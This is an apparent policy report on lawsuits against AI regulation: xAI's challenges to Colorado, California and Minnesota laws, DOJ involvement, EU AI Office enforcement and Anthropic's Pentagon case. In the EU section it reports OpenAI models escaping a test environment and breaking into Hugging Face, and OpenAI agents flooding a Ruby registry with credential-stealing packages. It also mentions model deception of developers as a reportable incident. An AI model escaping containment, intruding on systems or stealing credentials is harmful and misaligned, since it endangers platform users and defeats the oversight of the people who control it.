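The First Amendment protects companies from being forced to speak as well as from censorship. Courts are fairly lenient when a law makes a business state plain facts about its product, and much stricter when the business has to take a position on a contested subject. In 2024, for example, the Ninth Circuit blocked part of a California law that made social media platforms report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech. xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), which opened the Colorado case, extends the argument to the output of xAI's Grok model, which it treats as the company's own speech. On that view, a duty to prevent discriminatory output is a duty to change what the company says.

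The Equal Protection Clause restricts laws that treat people differently by race or sex. To find and remove a disparity between groups, a company has to look at who belongs to which group, and the federal government argues that a law against biased software therefore pushes companies into making decisions by race and sex. Colorado's 2024 act also exempted efforts to increase diversity or redress past discrimination. According to the government's complaint, quoted by Proskauer, this exemption "expressly authorizes intentional differential treatment".

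A law can also be too vague to enforce. xAI objected that Colorado's act did not properly define terms such as "algorithmic discrimination" and left the attorney general, who would enforce the act, to decide what they meant. A state can often fix this problem by defining the terms more clearly.

States may not place excessive burdens on trade with other states, even where Congress has passed no law on the subject. xAI, which has no offices in Colorado, argued that the state's act would reach AI systems anywhere in the country if they affected a single Colorado resident. This argument became weaker in 2023, when the Supreme Court rejected a similar challenge to California's rules on pork from other states.

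Federal law overrides conflicting state law, which lawyers call *pre-emption*. A challenge on this ground needs a conflicting federal law, and Congress has not passed a general one on AI. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reports that in June 2026 two House members, one from each party, published a draft bill that would stop states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models". If Congress passed a similar bill, pre-emption would become the strongest ground for challenging state laws on frontier AI.

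Two further arguments work only against agencies: that the agency had no authority to make the rule, or that it reasoned badly. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court strengthened the first argument by ending judges' deference to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes. A federal agency that stretches an old statute to cover AI will now find its rule harder to defend, as the SEC would have with its abandoned proposal on predictive analytics. *Loper Bright* does not bind state courts interpreting state statutes, so it matters much less to agencies in California or Colorado.

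Neither argument works against a legislature, which doesn't get its authority from a statute and seldom has to justify its reasoning. An audit requirement in a statute is therefore harder to challenge in court than the same requirement in an agency's rules.

### Which duties are most exposed

The arguments threaten some duties far more than others.

| Duty | Main arguments against it | Legal exposure |
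|---|---|---|
| Publishing a safety framework | Compelled speech, particularly if the company must give opinions on disputed risks; loss of trade secrets | Moderate, and lower if the law asks only for facts |
| Reporting incidents to a regulator | Vagueness, if the law doesn't say what counts as an incident | Low, because the report is mostly factual and need not be public |
| Audits and impact assessments | Burden on interstate commerce; vagueness; compelled speech if the company must publish the results; lack of authority if only an agency's rule requires them | Moderate |
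| Preventing biased outcomes | Equal protection; free speech; vagueness | High |

These ratings are estimates based on the arguments companies have made so far, because appeals courts have barely begun to rule on duties of this kind. They suggest that Colorado's 2024 act would be easier for a company to challenge in court than a law that only requires developers to report accidents.

### Colorado's officials against their own law

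Colorado's act, SB 24-205, covered AI systems that help decide who gets things such as a job, a loan, a home or medical care. Governor Jared Polis signed it on 17 May 2024 and published his reservations at the same time. A month later he, Attorney General Phil Weiser and Senator Robert Rodriguez, who had introduced the bill, announced that they wanted to revise it.

In May 2025 Polis, Weiser and four other leading Democrats asked the legislature to postpone the act until January 2027. In August Weiser called the act "really problematic". In a special session that month, the legislature moved the starting date from 1 February to 30 June 2026 but could not agree on anything else. xAI includes all these remarks in its complaint and uses them against the state.

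Polis had meanwhile convened a working group, which published a draft replacement on 17 March 2026 (Cahill, *xAI Sues To Enjoin Colorado's AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date*, 2026). The draft would have removed the requirements for bias audits and detailed plans to reduce risks, and relied mainly on notices to the people affected. The governor's office said that both industry and consumer advocates broadly supported it (Bloomberg Government, *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction*, 2026).

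xAI sued Weiser on 9 April, 23 days after the draft came out. On 24 April the Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side, and all three parties asked the court to suspend it. Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung agreed on 27 April and ordered Weiser not to enforce the act for the time being.

Legislators introduced the replacement, SB 26-189, on 1 May. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), the bill's official page, shows that the Senate passed it by 34 votes to 1 on 7 May and the House by 57 to 6 two days later. The Senate accepted the House's amendments on 12 May, again by 34 to 1. Polis signed the bill on 14 May, and the 2024 act never took effect.

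### What the replacement removed and what it kept

| | 2024 act (SB 24-205) | 2026 act (SB 26-189) |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | Developers and deployers must take reasonable care to prevent it | No separate duty; existing discrimination law applies, and the act divides fault between developer and deployer |
| Risk management | Deployers must run a programme and assess impacts every year | Dropped |
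| Reports to the attorney general | Within 90 days of finding discrimination | Dropped, but companies must keep records for at least three years |
| Information for deployers | Includes known risks of discrimination | Covers intended uses, types of training data, known limits and how to review results |
| Rights after an unfavourable decision | Explanation, correction of data, and an appeal with human review where feasible | Explanation within 30 days, correction of data, and meaningful human review where commercially reasonable |
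| Enforcement | Attorney general only, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation | Attorney general only, who must allow 60 days to fix a curable violation until 2030 |
| Start | 1 February 2026, then 30 June 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

*The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026), by the law firm Jones Walker, points out that some of the surviving duties may be harder to carry out than the old ones because they apply to individual decisions. The person who reviews a decision must have training and the power to overrule the software, and must not simply defer to it.

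Some changes went against companies. They lost a defence that the 2024 act had given to firms that followed a recognised risk framework and found and fixed their own violations. The new act also voids contract terms that would make someone else pay for a company's discriminatory use of the technology, according to Holland & Knight (2026). Overall, though, the new act requires much less of companies before anything goes wrong.

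### Did the lawsuit kill the 2024 act?

Some reports say xAI's suit ended Colorado's AI anti-discrimination act, or at least helped to end it. Tech Times' *Colorado's AI Anti-Discrimination Law Is Dead Before It Ever Took Effect* (2026) attributes the act's end to a combination of the suit, the Justice Department's intervention and the replacement bill.

The timing suggests that the suit doesn't deserve much of the credit. Polis and Weiser had wanted changes for almost two years. The working group's draft had already dropped the audits before xAI sued, and the bill that passed reflects the group's recommendations, according to Mondaq's *Colorado AI Law In Flux*. Legislators also had two deadlines unrelated to xAI, the end of their session on 13 May and the start of the old act on 30 June. Brianna Titone, who had co-sponsored the 2024 act, expected a rewrite to pass in time and told Bloomberg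 Government in April that waiting until the end of a session was normal for a subject this complicated.

However, fear of a lawsuit could have influenced the draft earlier. On 11 December 2025, after the working group had formed but before it reported, President Trump issued an executive order that criticised the Colorado act and told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. The group's members knew, or could easily have known, that a federal suit was likely. But the officials' public complaints before that date were about innovation, unclear wording and businesses leaving the state, and those alone are enough to explain the draft.

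The suit may have affected the details. *Colorado’s unprecedented AI law can’t be enforced yet, judge rules* (Colorado Politics, 2026) reports that Rodriguez was circulating his own draft in late April, so the negotiations were still open when the Justice Department got involved. The final act removes every reference to algorithmic discrimination, as CFO Dive notes. A lawyer worried about the two complaints would have recommended that change, but it also follows from dropping the duty to prevent such discrimination, so it doesn't show that the lawyers prompted it.

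The suit therefore probably gave legislators one more reason for a repeal that most of them already intended. The repeal did not result from a court loss and, on present evidence, was not mainly an attempt to avoid one.

### An act in force that nobody can enforce

The order of 27 April had a clearer effect, and it outlasted the act that xAI was challenging. According to the docket reproduced in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, the order also covers any replacement that legislators passed in the same session. Weiser may not bring a case or even open an investigation over violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction. The order's wording does not limit this protection to xAI, so every company that uses automated decision-making in Colorado benefits from a lawsuit that only xAI paid for.

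xAI does not have to request the injunction until 28 days after the state finally adopts its rules under the new act. Colorado adopted them on 19 November, according to the National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection*. If the 28 days began then, xAI has until 17 December. A court in California took 47 days to decide a similar request from the company. At that pace Colorado's court would rule in early February 2027, and the protection would end in the middle of that month, about six and a half weeks after the act takes effect. Violations during those weeks would stay exempt from enforcement even afterwards.

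Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) warns that xAI might not file at all. The order has no provision for that, though Weiser could presumably ask the court to lift it.

Weiser gave up little in April by making concessions on the 2024 act, because he had not written its rules, his office did not plan to enforce it without them, and everyone expected the legislature to replace it. He gave up more by including the replacement. The judge found that a pause would save everyone money and would not harm people outside the case. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, objected that Colorado officials had once again put off protecting people from real harms.

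Weiser agreed to delay enforcement before any judge had considered whether either act was constitutional, so the delay counts as an anticipatory effect. The effect is probably modest, because a long delay would require a slow court or an appeal, and the duties themselves still apply from 1 January.

Weiser's department also made concessions while it wrote the rules. It received more than sixty comments on its August proposal and issued a revised draft on 6 October, according to Mondaq's *Colorado’s Interim Draft ADMT Rules*. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce welcomed several of the revisions but complained that other provisions still went beyond the act. That complaint could later become a legal challenge to the department's authority.

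The department did not give way on every point. The Chamber had also wanted more time, but the department offered only a statement that Weiser would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. Crenshaw objected that this promise would not bind anyone, and asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first duties. The department kept the January date. A company that declines to offer human review because of the cost must also support that decision with specific evidence.

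### California's training-data law

Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers of generative AI to publish a summary of the data they used to train their systems. The summary must cover twelve topics, which according to Lawfare include the general sources of the data, its approximate size, and whether it includes copyrighted or personal material.

xAI sued three days earlier. It made three objections, which PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* and Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026) describe. The law forces it to speak, it argued, and the law is too vague. xAI also invoked the Fifth Amendment, which says that the government may not take private property without paying for it. Its datasets are trade secrets, and on its argument a secret loses its value once the owner has to publish it.

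On 4 March Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continued. He wrote that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits", according to MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026). But a preliminary injunction normally requires a challenger to show that it will probably win, so a company with a 40% chance would fail the test. The ruling therefore leaves open whether the law is constitutional, as Jones Walker's *When Courts Become the Regulator* stresses.

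The judge also criticised xAI for relying on "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). A company usually benefits from knowing more than its regulator, but in a case about secrets it has to give the judge specific facts, not just legal arguments, about how publication would harm it. A challenger with more specific evidence might fare better, so this defeat need not discourage further cases.

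xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit. In a brief that Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers* describes, California replied that the law serves an important public interest in transparency. The three judges heard the case on 18 November and seemed sceptical of xAI's position, according to the legal reporter Dorothy Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*. They mentioned recent decisions in which their court had upheld disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change. Judges' questions are an unreliable guide to their decisions, but the law has been in force throughout. So far it has suffered neither a court loss nor any visible anticipatory effect.

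### Minnesota and the cost of waiting

Minnesota passed a law in 2026 against "nudification", the use of AI to add realistic nudity to a picture of someone. Each violation carries a penalty of $500,000. xAI sued on 27 July, five days before the law took effect, arguing that it restricts lawful speech as well as abuse.

In xAI's challenge to Minnesota's nudify ban, the judge refused an emergency order on 31 July and a preliminary injunction on 4 September, and xAI appealed the same day. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* summarises the judge's reasons. xAI had waited almost three months after the state enacted the law, which suggested that it faced no urgent harm, and the balance of harms and the public interest strongly favoured the state. The judge did not discuss whether xAI's free speech argument was right. The Justice Department supported xAI in this case too (Constantin, 2026,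 *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*), but this did not change the result. This episode is also neither a court loss nor an anticipatory effect.

The three cases are roughly comparable because the plaintiff and its resources were the same each time. California and Minnesota defended their laws and kept them in force, while Colorado agreed to a pause. Colorado's law was more vulnerable to a legal challenge, but its attorney general had also spent two years asking for changes to it. Three cases are too few to separate these explanations, but they suggest that a rich company can't always stop a state from enforcing a law simply by suing.

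### California's privacy agency

The strongest evidence that fear of lawsuits changed an AI rule still comes from the California Privacy Protection Agency's April 2025 board meeting. The public record does not show how many votes that fear influenced or what the agency's lawyers advised in private.

Board member Alastair Mactaggart objected that the agency was exceeding its authority. That would justify dropping the restriction on using personal data to train AI, and perhaps also narrowing the definition of automated decision-making. It is less convincing as a reason to drop the restriction on targeted advertising, because targeting people with their personal data is much closer to what a privacy agency is meant to regulate. Opponents could still dispute how much authority the agency's statute gave it over advertising.

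The cuts did not match the legal weaknesses as closely as would be expected if legal caution had been the only motive. The agency was also under political pressure, so the prospect of legal challenges explains only part of its retreat, and how large a part is unknown.

### When the federal government sues

Trump's December 2025 order created an AI Litigation Task Force inside the Justice Department. The order, as quoted in Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law*, gives the task force the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws that conflict with the administration's policy. Attorney General Pam Bondi launched the task force on 9 January 2026. According to JD Supra's *Navigating the Emerging Federal-State AI Showdown*, an internal memorandum lists possible grounds for these challenges, including interference with interstate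 commerce, conflict with federal law and any other ground Bondi considers appropriate.

The attorney general chairs the Task Force, whose members include officials from the Solicitor General's office, according to Baker Botts' *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force*. The Commerce Department was supposed to help it choose targets by publishing a list of "onerous" state laws by 11 March, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The Task Force is a repeat player by design, so it can start with the state law that is easiest to attack and use the result against others.

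Colorado's act suited that purpose, but Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* notes that the department's announcement never mentioned the Task Force and that the complaint did not address effects on other states. The department relied on equal protection, which had a procedural advantage because the Civil Rights Act of 1964 gives the federal government an automatic right to join an equal protection case that the attorney general certifies as important to the public. The department joined 15 days after xAI sued, and a judge approved its request the same day.

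In the earlier worked example, a regulator could avoid a lawsuit by keeping its rule mild enough. If the federal government sues at its own expense, a company's cost can fall close to zero, and then no rule is mild enough to be safe from a lawsuit. But the government chooses its cases for its own reasons, which may have little to do with what a rule costs companies. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reports that a new federal proposal still cited Colorado's act as a problem in July 2026, two months after the state had repealed it.

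It also makes capture harder to identify. If a state weakens a law because the president's lawyers object to its treatment of race, companies may benefit without having influenced anyone. If the industry persuaded the president to send the lawyers, the federal government may have been captured rather than the state, and evidence of that would come from records of lobbying and appointments.

The Justice Department's announcement (2026) gives some support to both accounts. It quotes one senior official who attacks "woke DEI ideology", a reference to diversity programmes, and another who says that America must remove barriers to innovation. *Elon Musk's xAI sues Colorado over AI consumer protection law* (KUNC, 2026) also reports that Musk was a close ally of Trump. None of this proves that xAI asked for the government's help or needed to ask.

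Carpenter's suggestion to measure the public interest by the state's statute doesn't help here, because the dispute is about whether the Constitution allows that statute. A ruling on the merits would answer that question, but the Colorado case has not produced one. If xAI lets the case lapse, the federal argument will have put pressure on a state without any court deciding whether the argument was correct.

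### The frontier laws

California's SB 53 is the most important American law on frontier developers in force. It requires the largest of them to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents to the state. No developer appears to have challenged it in court by late November 2026. There is too little information about the comparable laws in New York and Illinois to say the same of them.

On 4 November 2026, Google, Meta and TikTok filed separate suits against AB 1709, a California law that bars social media sites from offering autoplay and recommended content to children under 16 (*Social media companies sue California over new law restricting use for children*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). They rely on the First Amendment and on a federal law that protects platforms from liability for what their users post. Meta and others were already fighting an earlier California law on addictive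 feeds. Both laws take effect on 1 January 2027 and would change products that earn these companies money.

Publishing a safety framework, as SB 53 requires, costs a frontier developer far less than redesigning a feed used by millions of teenagers. That alone could explain why Google and Meta have gone to court over feed rules but apparently not over SB 53. Legislators might also have kept SB 53 mild enough to avoid a lawsuit, as Mashaw and Harfst believe the car safety agency did with its later standards. But politics is a more obvious reason for the milder law than fear of the courts, since California's governor vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. SB 53 is graded "neither" for now because there is no suit and no direct evidence that anyone weakened the law to prevent one.

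A challenge could still come late, since xAI sued only days before the laws in California and Minnesota took effect. Developers will learn from the Ninth Circuit's decision on training data how much a state can make them publish. Others have started to use the courts against developers. In November 2026 advocacy groups sued leading AI companies to freeze their models, citing "catastrophic" risks, according to Scripps News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze models, warning of 'catastrophic' risks* (2026). The groups want a court to impose restrictions that legislators have not.

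## Would frontier developers have the same effect as utilities and banks?

Frontier developers can afford to challenge every decision a regulator makes about them, but regulators have made very few so far. Any forecast of what happens when they make more has to rest on comparisons with utilities and banks, and with how large technology companies have treated European regulators. One of those companies, Google, also trains frontier models and has been fighting the European Commission, the EU's executive, for more than a decade.

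### Three industries compared

| Condition | Utilities | Banks | Frontier developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often does the regulator decide about the same firm? | Every five years in Australia and Britain, with many judgements each time | All year, mostly in private | Rarely so far, but possibly with every new model |
| How much money is at stake? | About A$3 billion for the New South Wales networks | Billions of dollars of capital at the largest banks | In the EU, a fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover, and perhaps more if an order holds up a product |
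| Who pays the lawyers? | The company | The bank, or a trade association on behalf of many | The developer, sometimes with help from the US government |
| How large is the knowledge gap? | Moderate, because the regulator can compare companies | Moderate, because examiners inspect the largest banks all year | Large |
| Can a challenge leave the firm worse off? | Seldom in Australian energy, but yes in British water | Seldom | Seldom for an order, but yes in principle for an EU fine |
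| Does suing hurt the firm's reputation? | Little, because customers can't leave | Little through an association, more if a bank sues its own supervisor | Probably, after the incidents of 2026 |
| Do firms want the same thing? | Mostly | Mostly, on general rules | On burdens they all carry, but not on access to one another's products |

Appeals became routine in Australian energy because each network faced a series of regulatory decisions and risked little by contesting them. AI developers also risk little, but they don't yet face such a series. For now they behave more like banks, which sue over general rules and seldom over decisions about themselves. For instance, all three of xAI's suits against American states challenged statutes. That could change once a regulator starts giving orders to individual developers, which the European Commission gained the power to do on 2 August 2026.

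### The AI Office's staff and budget

The Commission enforces the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models through its AI Office. The office has 145 staff in six teams, with 34 people working on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety, according to a Commission official cited in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). The unit that will use the new enforcement powers has 36 people, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The Commission's Henna Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that most of the safety unit's staff have technical backgrounds. But *EU blir världens AI-polis* (Dagens PS) reports that enforcement will probably take more than 150 people, and that the EU's rigid pay scales make it hard to compete with private AI salaries.

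The Commission has proposed 38 additional posts. It put the cost of the office's extra enforcement work at about €7.7 million for 2027, which includes roughly €109,000 in staff costs for each post. If the existing staff cost the same, all 145 cost around €16 million a year. The €890 million that the Commission fined Google in July 2026, in a case about its search engine and app store, would pay them for more than 50 years. (The AI Office doesn't get to keep fines.)

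Such comparisons overstate how unequal the contest is, because the Commission's own legal service defends its decisions in court. But the AI Office has to supply the facts, and a developer can make that very slow. Eight Australian networks once sent their regulator 110,000 pages with their initial proposals. If each of the AI Office's 36 enforcers read 50 pages a day and did no other work, they would need about 12 weeks to read that much.

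### Facts inside the laboratories and untested law

An energy regulator can check one network's costs against another's. An AI regulator would find this kind of comparison harder. The most important facts about a new model, such as how it behaves with its safeguards switched off, are at first known only to the company that trained it, and rival companies keep the same facts about their own models secret.

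The AI Act lets the AI Office demand documents, evaluate models itself and request access to them. It sent its first requests for information in late August 2026. Some went to developers of the most advanced models and concerned security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Others went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a detailed summary of their training data nor joined informal talks with the office. A company that gives incorrect or misleading information risks a fine.

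Requests only help if officials know what to ask about, so the Act also requires developers of the most capable models to report "serious incidents". The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* explains that nobody can be sure what the term means, because legislators wrote the definition for finished AI systems and never adapted it to the models inside them. The definition covers death and serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment.

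In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, an AI development platform. On a literal reading of the list of reportable incidents, OpenAI had nothing to report. The only item that plausibly fits is harm to property, which seems to mean physical objects, and the break-in damaged nothing physical. The Commission's guidelines add serious cybersecurity breaches to the list, but they don't bind the courts.

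OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack anyway. It did not report an incident in May in which its agents flooded a public registry of Ruby software with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. If the Commission fined a developer for not reporting a similar incident, the developer could reasonably argue that the Act never required a report, and a ruling would settle the question for everyone. But if officials expected to lose, they might not bring the case, and the narrow reading would prevail without any judge having endorsed it.

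California's SB 53 has a related weakness. It counts a model's deception of its developer as an incident only if the deception "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". The Institute for Law & AI doubts that even the developer could judge this with confidence, and the state knows less than the developer.

### How a provider could contest a Commission decision

Before the Commission fines a provider, it must share its preliminary findings and let the provider respond. The provider can challenge a decision in the General Court, the lower of the EU's two courts, within two months plus a ten-day allowance for distance. It can seek annulment on the grounds that the Commission lacked the power to act, broke an essential procedural rule, misapplied the law or misused its powers. In this judicial review, the judges traditionally give the Commission some latitude on complex technical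 questions. The losing side can appeal to the Court of Justice, but only on points of law.

The court can scrutinise fines more closely because the AI Act lets it cancel, reduce or increase them, which amounts to merits review of the sum. A provider that contests a fine could therefore end up paying more, just as a British water company could lose revenue by appealing. However, EU judges rarely raise fines.

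Providers may also have nothing to challenge in court yet. Mätzler notes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office headed its first letters "Simple request for information". In competition cases, a company generally can't sue over a simple request, only over a binding decision that orders it to answer. If judges treat the AI Act the same way, providers won't be able to sue until the AI Office orders them to do something.

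A decision stays in force while a provider challenges it in court, unless the court grants interim relief. The provider must ask for that relief and show that it has an arguable case, that waiting would cause it serious and irreparable harm, and that the balance of interests favours suspension.

The nearest model for such a case is Google's current legal challenge under the Digital Markets Act (DMA), an EU law that puts special duties on the largest platforms. In July 2026 the Commission ordered Google to open features of its Android phone software to competing AI assistants and to share search data with rivals, including AI services that offer search. Google has asked the General Court to annul both decisions and grant interim relief, according to Macfarlanes' *The Price Of Being A Gatekeeper* (2026). Google's warning about the data order, reported in Euronews' *Google appeals EU data-sharing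 order, warns of 'irreversible harm'* (2026), closely matches the legal test for interim relief. A developer that had to give outsiders access to an unreleased model could make the same argument, since it can't take back a secret it has disclosed.

The argument sometimes works for a while. In September 2023 a judge suspended Amazon's duty to publish a register of the advertisements on its site. The Court of Justice restored the duty six months later.

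### Models change faster than courts rule

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026. Judging by the version numbers, it updated the model roughly every two months. European procedures take far longer, with one exception.

| Process | Length |
|---|---|
| The Commission's Android and search data orders, from opening to final decision | 6 months |
| OpenAI's progress from GPT-5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | 11 months |
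| Average appeal to the Court of Justice in 2025 | 15 months |
| The investigation that led to Google's €890 million fine | 28 months |
| Average EU antitrust case that ends in a prohibition | 45 months |
| Google's challenge to its 2018 Android fine | 8 years |

The 15-month figure comes from the Court of Justice of the European Union and excludes the time a case first spends in the General Court. The antitrust average comes from a 2025 Commission study, as reported by PYMNTS. The Android case ended in July 2026, when the Court of Justice dismissed Google's last appeal (Stanciuc, 2026, *Google loses final appeal over record €4.1 billion EU Android fine*).

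Replacing models quickly helps the developer only if the lawsuit delays the duty. Suppose the AI Office orders a developer to fix a dangerous flaw in a model that will be on sale for 11 months, and the courts take three years to decide the case. If a judge suspends the order, the developer withdraws the model before it has to fix the flaw, and losing the case costs it only legal fees. If the order stays in force, the developer has to fix the flaw straight away, and winning three years later is worth little. Under EU law, the order stays in force by default. In Colorado, however, the attorney general agreed to a pause that put xAI in roughly the same position as a developer whose order has been suspended.

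### How large technology companies have treated European regulators

The fullest record comes from Ireland, where many American technology companies have their European headquarters. Ireland's Data Protection Commission has issued nine of the ten largest fines under the EU's privacy law, according to the law firm CMS. The commission's *Fines*, last updated in April 2026, lists 35 fines totalling €4.04 billion.

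Companies have appealed all ten fines above €17 million. Meta and its subsidiaries account for seven of the ten and TikTok for two. Most of the smaller fines went to public bodies and local firms, and the regulator has collected 20 of the 23 below €1 million. Altogether it has collected about €20 million, or 0.5% of the total.

This pattern reflects incentives as well as wealth. Under Irish law, a company doesn't have to pay a fine until a court confirms it, and an appeal delays that confirmation. At an interest rate of 3%, keeping €4 billion for another year is worth about €120 million, unless a court later adds interest, so an appeal can be profitable even if the company expects to lose. By contrast, a county council appealing a €50,000 fine could easily spend more than that on lawyers.

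The record against the European Commission is more mixed. These are some of the best-known cases:

| Company | What it contested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Google | €2.42 billion fine for favouring its own shopping service (2017) | Lost in 2024 |
| Google | Android fine (2018) | Lost in 2026, after a lower court had cut the fine slightly to €4.1 billion |
| Google | €1.49 billion fine over search advertising contracts (2019) | Won in the General Court in 2024 |
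| Meta | The fee it pays for supervision under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms | Won in 2025 because the Commission had used the wrong kind of legal act, but the Commission got a year to correct it |
| Amazon | Its classification as a very large platform under the same law | Lost in the General Court in 2025 |
| Apple | €500 million fine under the DMA (2025) | Sued in 2025 |
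| X | €120 million fine under the Digital Services Act (2025) | Sued in 2026 |

Although a list of famous cases can't give a reliable win rate, it shows that all five companies contest important decisions and that the Commission sometimes gets the law wrong. Meta's successful challenge to the fee, for example, made the Commission follow the proper procedure.

### Did the appeals make regulators cautious?

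The Irish regulator doesn't appear to have retreated. Its fines came to €225 million in 2021, just over €1 billion in 2022, €1.55 billion in 2023 and €652 million in 2024, according to The Irish Times' *Data Protection Commission owed more than €4 billion in fines* (2026). The fall after 2023 is weak evidence of a retreat, since a single Meta fine made up €1.2 billion of the 2023 total. In February 2026 the regulator opened an inquiry into X and its Grok model, its fifth active large-scale investigation of the company, according to The Irish Times' *How Ireland’s regulators are taking action against Big Tech* (2026).

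It is slow, however. In November 2026 the Data Protection Commission (2026) fined the company behind the dating app Tinder €11 million, in an inquiry it had opened in January 2020. Officials may have spent part of that time preparing for an appeal, but a shortage of staff would also cause delay, and no public information shows which was the cause.

The Commission's €890 million fine on Google also has more than one possible explanation. It came to well under 1% of the annual revenue of Alphabet, Google's parent company, while the DMA allows up to 10%. Officials may have chosen a modest sum because it was easier to defend in court, but EU law also requires penalties to be proportionate. *The High Stakes Behind the EU’s €890M Google DMA Fine* (Kirkwood, 2026) mentions earlier reports that the Commission had delayed the decision because it worried about President Trump's reaction. EU officials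 denied any link with trade tensions. If the reports were right, the Commission was cautious because of concern about Washington rather than the courts.

Google's long resistance may even have contributed to a stricter law, the DMA, though there were many other reasons for it. When the Commission opened its case about Google's search results in 2010, it had to prove that favouring Google's own shopping service was an abuse of dominance. EU legislators later banned such favouritism in the DMA, so the Commission no longer has to prove that it is an abuse. A company that fights every case for years gives legislators a reason to change the rules against it, as happened to the Australian networks in 2017.

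### Why developers may hold back

A reputation for suing benefits a company over many regulatory decisions, but by early December 2026 the AI Office was known to have used its new enforcement powers mainly to request information. A Commission official told Soares that the office wants a "constructive dialogue" with providers. This approach sounds more like bank supervision, which rarely ends in court, than like a price control.

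Some developers have publicly supported regulation. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French company Mistral signed the voluntary code of practice that goes with the AI Act's rules on models. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before California adopted it. OpenAI has called for common global standards for incident reporting, though in 2024 it opposed SB 1047, a California bill stricter than SB 53.

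A company that asks for regulation can still challenge a particular order in court, though it would be embarrassing to sue over the first rule it gets. Google signed the AI code and still went to court over the two DMA decisions, both of which affect its AI products.

Rivalry makes developers less likely to unite in some disputes. If Google loses its current cases, competing AI assistants will work better on Android phones and AI companies will get search data they now lack, so those companies have strong reason to side with the Commission. By contrast, a duty to test models or report incidents would burden every developer. A trade association could challenge it for all of them, as the banks' associations did with the stress tests, and no single developer would have to lead the case.

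The incidents of 2026 have also made suing politically riskier. The Hugging Face attack came just before the Commission's new powers took effect, and researchers and civil society groups urged it to use them "with confidence and resolve". A developer that challenged a safety inspection in court soon after such an attack would invite stricter laws. Some companies may accept that risk. xAI sued Minnesota over its ban on AI-generated nudity, even though opposing the ban was unpopular. An American company that sued in Europe might even gain favour at home, since Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies when it fined Google.

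Companies can also get rules changed without suing. In July 2026 the EU postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, before any court had ruled on them. As long as legislators are willing to postpone rules, a lawsuit is often the slower and riskier option.

### Anthropic's suit against the Pentagon

Developers also depend on governments as customers, which ought to make them reluctant to sue. Anthropic's dispute with the US Defense Department is the best test so far, although it wasn't about a safety rule. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to let the military use them for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain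 risk, a label the government had previously kept for foreign adversaries.

Anthropic sued ten days later. Its executives said the designation could cost it billions of dollars, according to The Daily Record's *Federal judge blocks Pentagon’s Anthropic blacklisting* (2026). Judge Rita Lin granted a preliminary injunction on 26 March, 17 days after the suit, and on 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on four of its five claims. According to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*, she found that the government had punished the company for its public criticism and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. A second suit, over a separate designation that could shut Anthropic out of civilian contracts, was still pending in Washington at the time.

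The case is good evidence that a developer will sue a powerful customer when enough is at stake. It isn't evidence of capture, because Anthropic was defending its limits on how people may use its models, and the judge found that the government had broken the law. A small company with the same facts would have deserved the same ruling, though it might have run out of money or customers before August.

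A regulator that knows too little can be too harsh as well as too lenient, and here the knowledge gap worked against the developer. The judge found that the Pentagon's risk assessment was "based on a core misunderstanding about how Anthropic's technology works", which the company could easily have cleared up if asked.

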